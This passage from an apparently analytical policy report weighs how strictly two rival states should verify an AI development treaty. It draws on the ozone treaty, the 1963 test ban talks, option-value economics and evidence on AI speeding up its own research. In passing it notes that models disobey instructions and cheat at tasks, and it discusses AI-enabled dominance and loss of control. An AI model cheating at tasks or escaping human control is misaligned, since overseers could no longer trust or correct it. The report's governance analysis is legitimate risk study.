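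A better rule would make loosening possible but slower than tightening. Under the MIRI draft, the council can permanently weaken the limits only by unanimous agreement. The technical body may also exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, unless a council member vetoes the exemption. The reason to loosen will usually be that the original test proved misleading or that defences improved, and rarely that AI became less capable. The treaty should therefore say what evidence of a misleading test or better defences would be enough.

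### The ozone precedent

Governments have run a treaty of this kind for decades. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires its parties to reassess their limits at least every four years in light of current science, technology and economics, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They try to reach consensus first, but if they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest.

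The outcome binds every party, even those that voted against it. By default it takes effect six months after the parties receive notice, under the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The parties soon used this power. In June 1990 they met in London and, citing the assessments, adopted the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which came into force the following March. They tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in November 1992, and those changes also bound every party, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Some steps were small. In the 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they cut one figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of substitute chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8.

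This is good evidence that states will accept a procedure whose results they don't yet know. It is weaker evidence for AI verification, because these steps restricted chemicals and didn't make inspections more intrusive. The voting rule also wouldn't work between two states, since neither A nor B would let the other outvote it.

The ozone treaty's timetable is the part least suited to AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold in the four years between ozone assessments, and more than fourfold in the eight months that the London changes took to come into force. The MIRI draft's review conferences, held three years apart, would also be far too slow without the draft's emergency powers.

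### What companies did at their own thresholds

Several AI companies have tried something closer to the adaptive position by publishing rules that commit them to particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

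The episode counts against promises that one party makes alone. Anthropic wrote its own rule and could rewrite it, and the change removed the pause in just the case where pausing would have helped a rival. A treaty would bind the rival as well, and neither state could loosen it without the other's consent. But a treaty reassures a state only if the state can tell whether its rival is complying, so an adaptive treaty needs reasonable verification from the start.

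OpenAI's thresholds did affect what it released. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyber capability, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the next level, "Critical". It planned to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold therefore led to restricted access rather than a halt, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

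About seven months passed between the two announcements. If A and B had used the High level as the trigger for a 12-month equipment installation, the equipment would have been ready in February 2027, five months after OpenAI declared its model Critical.

### When the evidence comes too late

Critics of the adaptive position fear that the evidence will arrive after the decisive step. Declared models may look harmless while a secret run passes the danger level, or a breakthrough may carry capability past both the trigger and the danger level between tests. Lowering the trigger helps a little, but it also causes more false alarms.

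The best reply is to install the equipment early and switch it on later, so that only the time it takes to switch on counts towards L. If that takes one month, the trigger can be set at 79 per cent of the danger level when capability doubles every 89 days, 84 per cent when it doubles every four months and 91 per cent when it doubles every seven months. Disagreement about the doubling time therefore has little effect on the trigger, though it made a fivefold difference with a 12-month installation.

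Even Barnett and Scher, whose *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes AI development on its present course as highly likely to end in catastrophe, have proposed something similar. In the scenario favoured in MIRI's summary of the same title, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI, and halt frontier development only at some later point.

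For A and B, early installation could mean fitting chips with monitors that don't yet report anything, putting sealed cameras in data centres, training inspectors, and agreeing on their access. While the equipment is switched off, it exposes no secrets and leaves the chips free to work, so the parties would postpone much of the burden of strict inspection.

Suppose that installing it adds 6 units to the cost of the middle standard. If a lead is not decisive and the strict standard never comes into force, the total cost is 10, which is 9 more than under the lax standard. If a lead is decisive and the evidence comes in time, the total is 40 for strict inspection plus the 6 for installation, which is 6 more than if the parties had been strict from the start. The largest regret is therefore 9, compared with 14 for the middle standard alone and 39 for the strict one.

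Late evidence harms this plan less than false triggers do. If the evidence comes too late, the parties face the middle standard's expected loss of 54, plus 6 for the equipment. Even if that happened half the time, the largest regret would be 13, still below 14. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the parties switch to the strict standard unnecessarily, the largest regret rises to 12.6, and above about 14 per cent they would do better to keep the middle standard and install nothing. These thresholds depend on the guess of 6, but they suggest that negotiators should worry about false triggers as well as late ones.

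Installing monitors early has its own problems. The parties can't install monitors that nobody has developed. A government that doubts a lead would ever be decisive has to pay its share now. The owner of a data centre would also have years to study an inactive monitor and look for a way round it. Switching the monitors on at random times for a few days would show whether they still worked, though it would reveal some of what the chips were doing.

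Inspectors also can't fit monitors to chips they haven't found. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen. The search for chips therefore has to start at full strength on the first day, even if most of the cameras stay off for years.

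## Would a secret lead be decisive?

The deterrence threshold, the regret tables and the triggers all depend on the probability that a secret lead would be decisive, and so far this report has only assumed a value for it. Experts disagree about that probability, partly because the question has several parts. For example, someone who expects AI to transform AI research within two years may still doubt that any lead would be enough to defeat a nuclear power.

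In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case that AI could give someone a decisive lead. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete that rise before a competitor a few months behind had begun it. A slower rise would leave several projects in contention.

A secret project needs four things to go its way. It has to get ahead of its rival, its AI has to speed up its own research, the lead has to survive the rival's response, and the leader has to turn it into lasting dominance. The chance of all four is the product of the chances of each, estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

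P(decisive) = P(gets ahead) × P(speeds up) × P(lasts) × P(dominates)

If each of the four chances were one half, their product would be about 6 per cent. That shouldn't reassure anyone much, because almost any event looks unlikely when split into enough parts. The parts also make one another more likely, since AI that made research ten times faster would make a lead both larger and harder to overtake.

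### Getting ahead unseen

AI companies already keep their best models to themselves. METR, the research organisation behind the task-length measurements, investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This practice will probably become more common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

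A government that judged its rivals by their published models would therefore be months out of date. But Anthropic had to hide only its results, while a project that breaks a treaty also has to hide its chips and staff.

Such a project does have one great advantage, because its rival has stopped. B only needs to pass the ceiling that A is keeping to, rather than overtake the best laboratory in an open race.

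The number of chips this takes is uncertain, because the earlier figure of 390 H100s for two months covers only a final training run, which is a small part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. At that ratio, B would need nearly 4,000 chips for two months, or 390 for 20 months. B could reduce this requirement by copying published methods or by doing its experiments in small runs that the treaty allows.

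Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed, but nobody knows how fast. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the efficiency of training as a whole improves by 3.5 or 10 times a year. For the first stage of training, they cite gains of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. After two years, a job that took 390 chips would take four at the fastest of these rates and about 170 at the slowest. The slow rate for small models is somewhat reassuring for inspectors, because a hidden project would probably operate at a small scale.

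Any government that can hide a few thousand chips seems able to get somewhat ahead of a rival that has stopped AI development. The argument that a secret lead would be decisive depends on that lead continuing to grow.

### Whether AI speeds up its own research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of how researchers now use AI. Some observers see the start of a loop in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Others compare this use of AI to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

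*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the first view. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people do the most advanced AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper estimates that if there were no obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's research would take about five weeks.

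Several things might hinder an intelligence explosion. Models still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, data and computing are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably close to the turning point, but they don't claim that the explosion has begun.

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's report of 5 November 2026. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

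This was more than some forecasters had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz grants that anyone who looked only at public models could fairly have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Naam (2026) made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, less than six weeks before METR published the internal figures.

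The report has serious weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before the speed-up may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of that either, because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

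Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the report, draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that companies also make progress by training with more computing each year, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better software depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for the easiest discoveries running out. If the process compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

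Her calculation also partly supports the sceptics. If researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress, labour is no longer the main constraint on progress, and adding millions of artificial researchers may help less than it sounds. She also notes that Anthropic's staff report working about 12 times as fast, close to her own estimate. Those answers came from informal polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

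### When the process feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this kind of progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research, which finds better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
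- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding people or chips.

They estimate that the product would reach 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, made AI research 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and rising. The loop therefore has about 60 per cent of the strength needed for the product to reach 1.

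This can be reconciled with METR's finding. If each gain leads to a further gain 60% as large, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 times the original gain. While a company keeps adding people and chips, a loop of that strength can make progress 2.5 times as fast as those additions would alone, without becoming self-sustaining. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself, but we would also see a doubling if the loop were on its way to sustaining itself.

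Cunningham and colleagues add that a loop might pass 1 for a while and then stall. AI may be very good at some parts of the work, such as making a program use its chips efficiently. But if the program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. After that, progress would depend on the parts that AI helps with less.

The time each trip round the loop takes also matters. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless each trip rapidly becomes almost instantaneous, which is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so runs could keep getting shorter. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential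 without ever becoming infinite, and a rival growing at that rate would still alarm a government.

### A laboratory that can't grow

All the evidence on pace comes from companies that can buy chips, hire openly and sell to the public. A hidden project can't easily do any of this, because each new building or recruit gives inspectors something else to find. Its situation is therefore close to the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues, which holds outside inputs constant. A company whose loop is at 0.6 can keep up its pace by spending more, but a hidden project with the same loop would slow down. Whether the loop has passed 1 therefore matters more for a hidden project than for an open one.

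Having a small staff is a handicap for now. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, and an assistant is less useful to a project with few people to help. This handicap could disappear suddenly if AI became able to do expert research alone, and METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

A secret project without customers gets no revenue or data from them, although a government can pay for the work from its own budget. But it can use the chips that would otherwise serve customers for research. In the economic model that Gan uses to study agreements, an open laboratory uses half its computing to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. A hidden laboratory could use 95 per cent for capability. But Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, so nearly doubling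 the share makes the work only 38 per cent faster.

If the hidden laboratory had a tenth as many chips as the open one, it would progress at 44 per cent of the open laboratory's pace at the same level of capability. Gan's takeoff starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

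| Laboratory | Time to complete takeoff under Gan's assumptions |
|---|---|
| Open, at full speed | 18 months |
| Hidden, a tenth of the chips, doubling every six months | about 29 months |
| Hidden, a tenth of the chips, with none added | about 6 years |

Gan calls these inputs a scenario, not estimates. Even so, they show how much a secret project would lose by staying small, in a model where AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. A hidden laboratory with half as many chips as the open one would progress at 97 per cent of its pace. So a state that secretly misused its large declared data centres would be a much more serious competitor than one with a bunker full of smuggled hardware.

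Secrecy also restricts what the AI can improve. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from wider loops in which it also improves chips or the whole industrial base. The wider loops would probably involve the semiconductor supply chain in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, or industry on a national scale. That seems hard to keep secret, so a secret project has to succeed through software alone.

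### Whether the lead would last

A leader that works in secret is harder to copy. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less to copy. If the leader kept its methods entirely secret, catching up would take about 20 months under Gan's equations.

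Anthropic's reason for censoring METR's report shows that companies take diffusion seriously. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The follower in those calculations is weaker than the leader, but in the running case the victim is a peer that has kept its declared chips and agreed not to use them for certain things. Gan finds that a follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

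The victim would be in an even stronger position against a hidden project with only a tenth as many chips. By the same formulas, the hidden AI would have to be more than a third of the way through takeoff before its greater ability made up for having fewer chips. Until then, a victim that resumed work at full scale would start catching up from the first day. This assumes the victim can resume at once, so a treaty that scattered research teams or scrapped their chips would reduce that advantage.

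Inspectors also have longer to find a slow project. A 5 per cent monthly chance of detection becomes 60 per cent over 18 months and 77 per cent over 29.

The strongest reason to think that a small lead could become decisive, as Chan and colleagues fear, is that most of the danger comes late. In Gan's baseline, the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last three of the 18 months. Even the hidden project that takes 29 months would make half its progress in the last four. Inspectors who found it in month 26 might see a modest lead and spend the next few weeks arguing about what it meant. This argument depends almost entirely on the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

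### From a lead to dominance

Even if all that has happened and B has AI that A can't match, B still has to make A do what B wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists ways people have suggested for doing this, including new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks and highly effective influence operations. Some writers think AI could even disrupt nuclear deterrence.

Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that a secret lead in AI could be decisive. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate, so an attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI probably wouldn't give a state a decisive advantage.

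The conditions are demanding, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose A could launch 300 warheads in retaliation, and B's AI had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the failures were independent, three warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be about 5 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, B would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

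B might avoid this by attacking something that all the warheads depend on. A cyber-attack that disabled A's chain of command could stop 300 launches as easily as one. This is the best argument that a secret lead could be decisive, and nobody can rule out such an attack by AI far more capable than people. But B couldn't rehearse the attack on A's real systems without risking discovery, and if the first attempt failed, A could retaliate against B's cities.

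Economic dominance takes longer and is harder to hide. A project with no customers earns nothing from its AI until it starts selling, and selling reveals its progress. Physical power also needs factories. *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper MK, reports that the paper by Chan and colleagues calls the effects of an intelligence explosion "uncertain" because new technology may have to wait for supply chains.

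AI that excels at AI research also doesn't have to excel at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow skills that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad skills that affect the wider economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a plan to disable a submarine fleet would work. A secret project might therefore build an AI that is the world's best machine learning engineer and still gain little from it.

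The side with a secret lead might also lose control of the AI it had built. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, an estimate based on judgement. The worry has spread to people who used to expect a more gradual takeoff. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The running case has no column for loss of control, which would hurt A as badly as a decisive lead for B and leave B with nothing.

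The winner of an AI race might gain only a partial advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the value of winning on a scale from 0, where the winner gets no advantage, to 1, where it takes everything. In the model, as this value falls, two rivals have reason to keep to a mutual pause in a wider range of circumstances. The paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't estimate where the real world lies on the scale.

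### What should change an estimate

Because the four chances multiply, the total can't exceed the smallest of them. A government that accepts everything Cotra says about pace but gives a leader only a 10 per cent chance of overcoming nuclear retaliation and dominating can't put the chance of a decisive lead above 10 per cent. If its rival's leaders put that limit at 50 per cent, deterring them in the running case could take 93 per cent detection rather than 75. News about faster AI research gets most of the attention, but it can't settle this kind of disagreement.

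METR's report should raise expectations that AI will speed up its own research, especially among people who had predicted almost no effect. It should raise them less for a secret project than for Anthropic, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout. It would be much more worrying if a laboratory's research accelerated for a year with a fixed stock of chips, or if Cunningham and colleagues' figure rose from 9 per cent to 15 or more. Expectations should fall if progress stalled once AI had finished the easily checked parts of the work.

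The chance that a secret project gets ahead undetected depends mostly on hardware. A thorough count of chips would lower that chance, and the discovery of a large hidden stock would raise it sharply, because a larger project would progress much faster. The chance should also rise if researchers found that small, permitted experiments were enough to develop the best methods.

To judge whether a secret lead would last, governments could track how long other developers take to match an unreleased model after learning that it exists. If those developers usually catch up within a few months, a secret lead seems unlikely to last. If they start to take longer despite having as many chips as the leaders, the leaders' own AI may be speeding up their research and widening the gap.

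Evidence about whether a secret AI lead would bring dominance would have to come from military systems. A demonstration that AI could reliably track missile submarines or break into a nuclear command network should raise the estimated likelihood of dominance more than another doubling of benchmark scores would. Better-protected command systems should lower it, and a state could build them regardless of its views on takeoff.

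## Which mistake can be undone: a standard too strict or one too lax?

A government that can't settle how likely a decisive lead is can instead consider which mistake it could undo. If A and B inspect too loosely, one of them could win lasting dominance that the other can't reverse, whereas they can send the inspectors home if the standard was too strict and AI turns out not to be decisive. On this argument, a government should start strict even if it thinks a decisive lead unlikely, because it can loosen the standard once it knows more.

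Economists have studied arguments of this form for fifty years, mostly about forests and the climate. Their work supports the argument under certain conditions, one of which is that the cautious choice is the reversible one.

### What an open option is worth

The theory goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by the French economist Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Only clearing the forest would be irreversible, because a preserved forest could still be logged later.

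Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods, with the uncertainty resolved at the start of the second. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose cleared land will be worth 12 in the second period, and standing forest will be worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances. An official who decides everything today plans to log, because 12 exceeds the forest's average value of 10. An official who waits will log only if the forest proves worthless, which yields an average of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 16. The option value is the difference between 16 and 12, so logging today makes sense only if it earns over 4 more in the first period than waiting does.

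In general,

option value = E[max(log, keep)] − max(E[log], E[keep])

where E means the average over what the official might learn. The first term picks the better choice in each case and then averages, while the second averages first and then picks. The first can never be smaller, so option value is never negative, even for an official who doesn't mind risk. But Fisher stresses that the option is worth something only if the official will learn more and can still act on it. If the news comes after the trees are down, the option value is zero.

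According to the asymmetry argument, an undetected decisive run would be irreversible, like clearing a forest. Strict inspection prevents such a run while governments learn about takeoff, so they should accept some extra burden for it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, defends a principle of this kind for the environment and cites Judge Richard Posner's version for the climate. Posner treats modest emission cuts now as a way to buy the option of slowing warming at lower cost later.

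Sunstein also discusses another sense of irreversibility, in which nothing of the same kind can replace what is lost, as when a species dies out. The loss of national independence is presumably irreversible in this sense, so the running case assigns 200 units to losing to a decisive rival only for convenience. He adds that seeing a loss this way doesn't by itself determine how much precaution to take.

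### When precaution is irreversible too

Most precautions cause some loss that can't be reversed. Sunstein's example is a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels and turns to nuclear power, which could do irreversible harm of its own. The money spent on cutting emissions also can't be recovered if warming proves mild. Some economists have therefore used option value to argue for investing less in emission cuts until more is known. Sunstein disagrees with them about the climate, but only after comparing the likely losses on each side.

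Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that the prospect of learning can be a reason for less precaution now. They compare two societies that use a substance whose harm builds up with use and that face the same risk, but only one expects its scientists to learn more. That society has a reason to wait, since it can cut back later by the right amount. It also has a reason to cut back early, since it will respond to good news by using more, which exposes it to more risk later.

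Expecting to learn more later favours early caution only if a society's prudence, its tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as its risk aversion. In one standard model of preferences, this holds only for people who are less risk-averse than someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. So a very risk-averse government might do less now because it expects to learn, contrary to what most advocates of precaution would expect.

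That result depends on a particular model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives analytical and numerical evidence that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though with exceptions. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) link option value to precaution and identify conditions under which the precautionary principle is efficient. But they explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. A and B are in a similar position, since each would like the other to make the sacrifices that caution requires.

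### What strict inspection uses up

Revealing secrets is the clearest example of a harm that can't be undone, because a state can expel inspectors but can't make them forget what they saw. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could photograph each other's territory freely and the two governments would exchange blueprints of their military sites. The Soviet Union refused. The proposal was meant to reduce fear of surprise attack, and Krass, in the SIPRI study, accepts that American officials sincerely held that fear. But the United States already had the weapons for a disarming strike on Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them. If the Soviet Union had agreed and relations had then soured, the United States would still have known where the Soviet bases were, even after the flights were cancelled.

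AI may also make old data more revealing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A state has to consider what its rival could learn from those records today and what a better AI could extract from them in ten years. Relaxing the standard in year five would stop new disclosures but would not protect the data already disclosed.

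Equipment is another such cost. The OECD notes that some policy spending is irreversible because it buys equipment that serves only one purpose, and that economists often give fishing fleets as an example. A monitor attached to an AI chip has an even narrower market. Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing every existing data centre chip with a more secure one would cost $120 billion. If governments had to do this, they could recover little of the money if they later changed their minds.

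Lost time also can't be recovered. Sunstein observes that if a government delays an oil project for five years, the country can never get back the use of the oil during those years. The same is true of research that would have run on idle chips. If a halt delayed a useful medicine by five years, lifting the halt would not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

The institutions may also outlast the reasons for them. A large inspectorate has staff and contractors who depend on its budget, and some of them will sincerely believe that the danger has not passed. The state that finds strict inspection easier to bear will have little reason to ease the burden on its rival. The MIRI draft requires unanimity to loosen the rules, so that state could block the change by withholding its vote.

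### Three inspections or seven

A demand for strict inspection can also cost the treaty itself, and the usual example is the nuclear test ban of 1963.

The American government wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Its instruments could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside the Soviet Union, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake. President Kennedy therefore insisted in March 1962 that an international body have the power to inspect a limited number of suspicious sites (*Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, 1962).

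The two governments had been arguing about that number since at least August 1960, when the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew that offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted inspections in principle. Kennedy (1963) welcomed this in a reply that the White House published the following month.

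Khrushchev was again offering two or three inspections, and the Soviets said the figure came from the Americans. In February 1963 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had agreed to three in a private talk the previous autumn. Dean (1963) set out that claim in a letter to Washington, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Kennedy said Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from 12 to 20. Whoever was right, it was now hard for Khrushchev to offer more or for Kennedy to accept so few.

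In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. When the Soviets broke off the private talks, American officials thought it was a tactic to get other countries to pressure the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes their view that the Soviet Union's basic desire for a test ban had not changed.

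That spring Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, drafted a joint message telling Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). In April their ambassadors reportedly suggested 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The press report of this suggestion (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*) adds that Khrushchev had just hinted he might withdraw his own offer.

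The negotiators avoided the problem by dropping underground tests from the treaty. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections. In July the American envoy Averell Harriman reached agreement in Moscow after 12 days of talks. The ban covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Both countries legally continued testing underground until the early 1990s, and a comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996.

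Suppose seismographs left 20 events unexplained in a year, five of them secret tests, and that an inspection always recognised a test site. Seven random inspections would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and three would have had a 60 per cent chance. If the Soviets had held only one test, the chances would have been 35 and 15 per cent. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but the treaty that resulted provided for none and allowed underground tests. For anyone who wanted those tests to stop, a ban with three inspections would have been better than that treaty.

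It is less clear that the demand for seven inspections lost the treaty. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. Burr and Montford (2003) stress that both governments faced pressure at home to keep testing. A high number was useful to officials who wanted to test, whatever the seismographs could detect, and Krass thinks the Americans made excessive inspection demands partly to delay or prevent agreements. Kennedy administration officials also disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy's letter mentions Congress's concerns, so he may have doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections.

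In March 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that recent advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, argued that the failure to agree on a full ban lost a chance to hold back new kinds of warhead, including tactical ones. He was writing for a peace group, and nobody can say which weapons such a ban would have stopped.

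The United States cut its demand from about 20 inspections to seven in under three years, so the demand was reversible. But Soviet willingness to accept any inspections disappeared in 1961, returned in late 1962 and was in doubt again by April 1963. A government that plans to ask for a lot and relax later needs its rival to still be willing to negotiate.

### Starting strict or starting lax

In the running case, suppose that A and B lose 40 under the strict standard, of which 15 is lost irrecoverably at the start and 25 builds up evenly over the life of the treaty. Suppose also that they learn halfway through whether a lead would be decisive. If they start strict and it wouldn't be, they have lost the 15 and half of the 25, or 27.5 in all, and can then relax the standard. If it would be decisive, they stay strict and lose the full 40.

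Starting lax costs 1 if a lead is not decisive. If it is decisive and they learn this in time, they tighten the standard, which adds 40 for a total of 41. (This assumes that starting late saves nothing, because inspectors have to search for chips that have had years to disperse.) If they learn too late, they face the lax standard's full expected cost of 131. If *q* is now the chance that they learn too late, the average cost in the decisive case is 41 + 90*q*.

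| Starting standard | Not decisive | Decisive, learned in time | Decisive, learned too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 | 41 | 131 |
| Middle | 4 | 44 | 54 |
| Strict | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Between strict and lax, starting strict is cheaper on average if the probability of decisiveness is above

26.5 / (27.5 + 90*q*)

That is about 73 per cent if *q* is 0.1 and about 37 per cent if *q* is 0.5. So irreversibility alone doesn't determine which standard to choose. A government that expects timely evidence should start with a lax standard even if it thinks a decisive lead is more likely than not.

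Starting with the middle standard and tightening it if necessary has the lowest expected loss of the three options when the probability that secret progress would be decisive is between about 38 and 82 per cent with a *q* of 0.1, or between 7.5 and 72 per cent with a *q* of 0.5. A greater risk of late evidence therefore mostly shifts the best choice from the lax standard to the middle one. Shifting it to the strict standard takes a larger loss from falling behind a decisive rival. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 200, then with a *q* of 0.5 starting strict would be the best choice whenever the probability of decisiveness was above about 18 per cent.

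### Which facts tip the balance

The irrecoverable share of strict inspection's loss of 40 affects the threshold at which strict beats lax less than *q* does. If none of the loss were irrecoverable, the threshold would be 66 per cent with a *q* of 0.1 and 29 per cent with a *q* of 0.5. If all of it were, the thresholds would be 80 and 46 per cent. Going from none to all raises the threshold by 17 points at most, whereas raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it by 36 in the original case.

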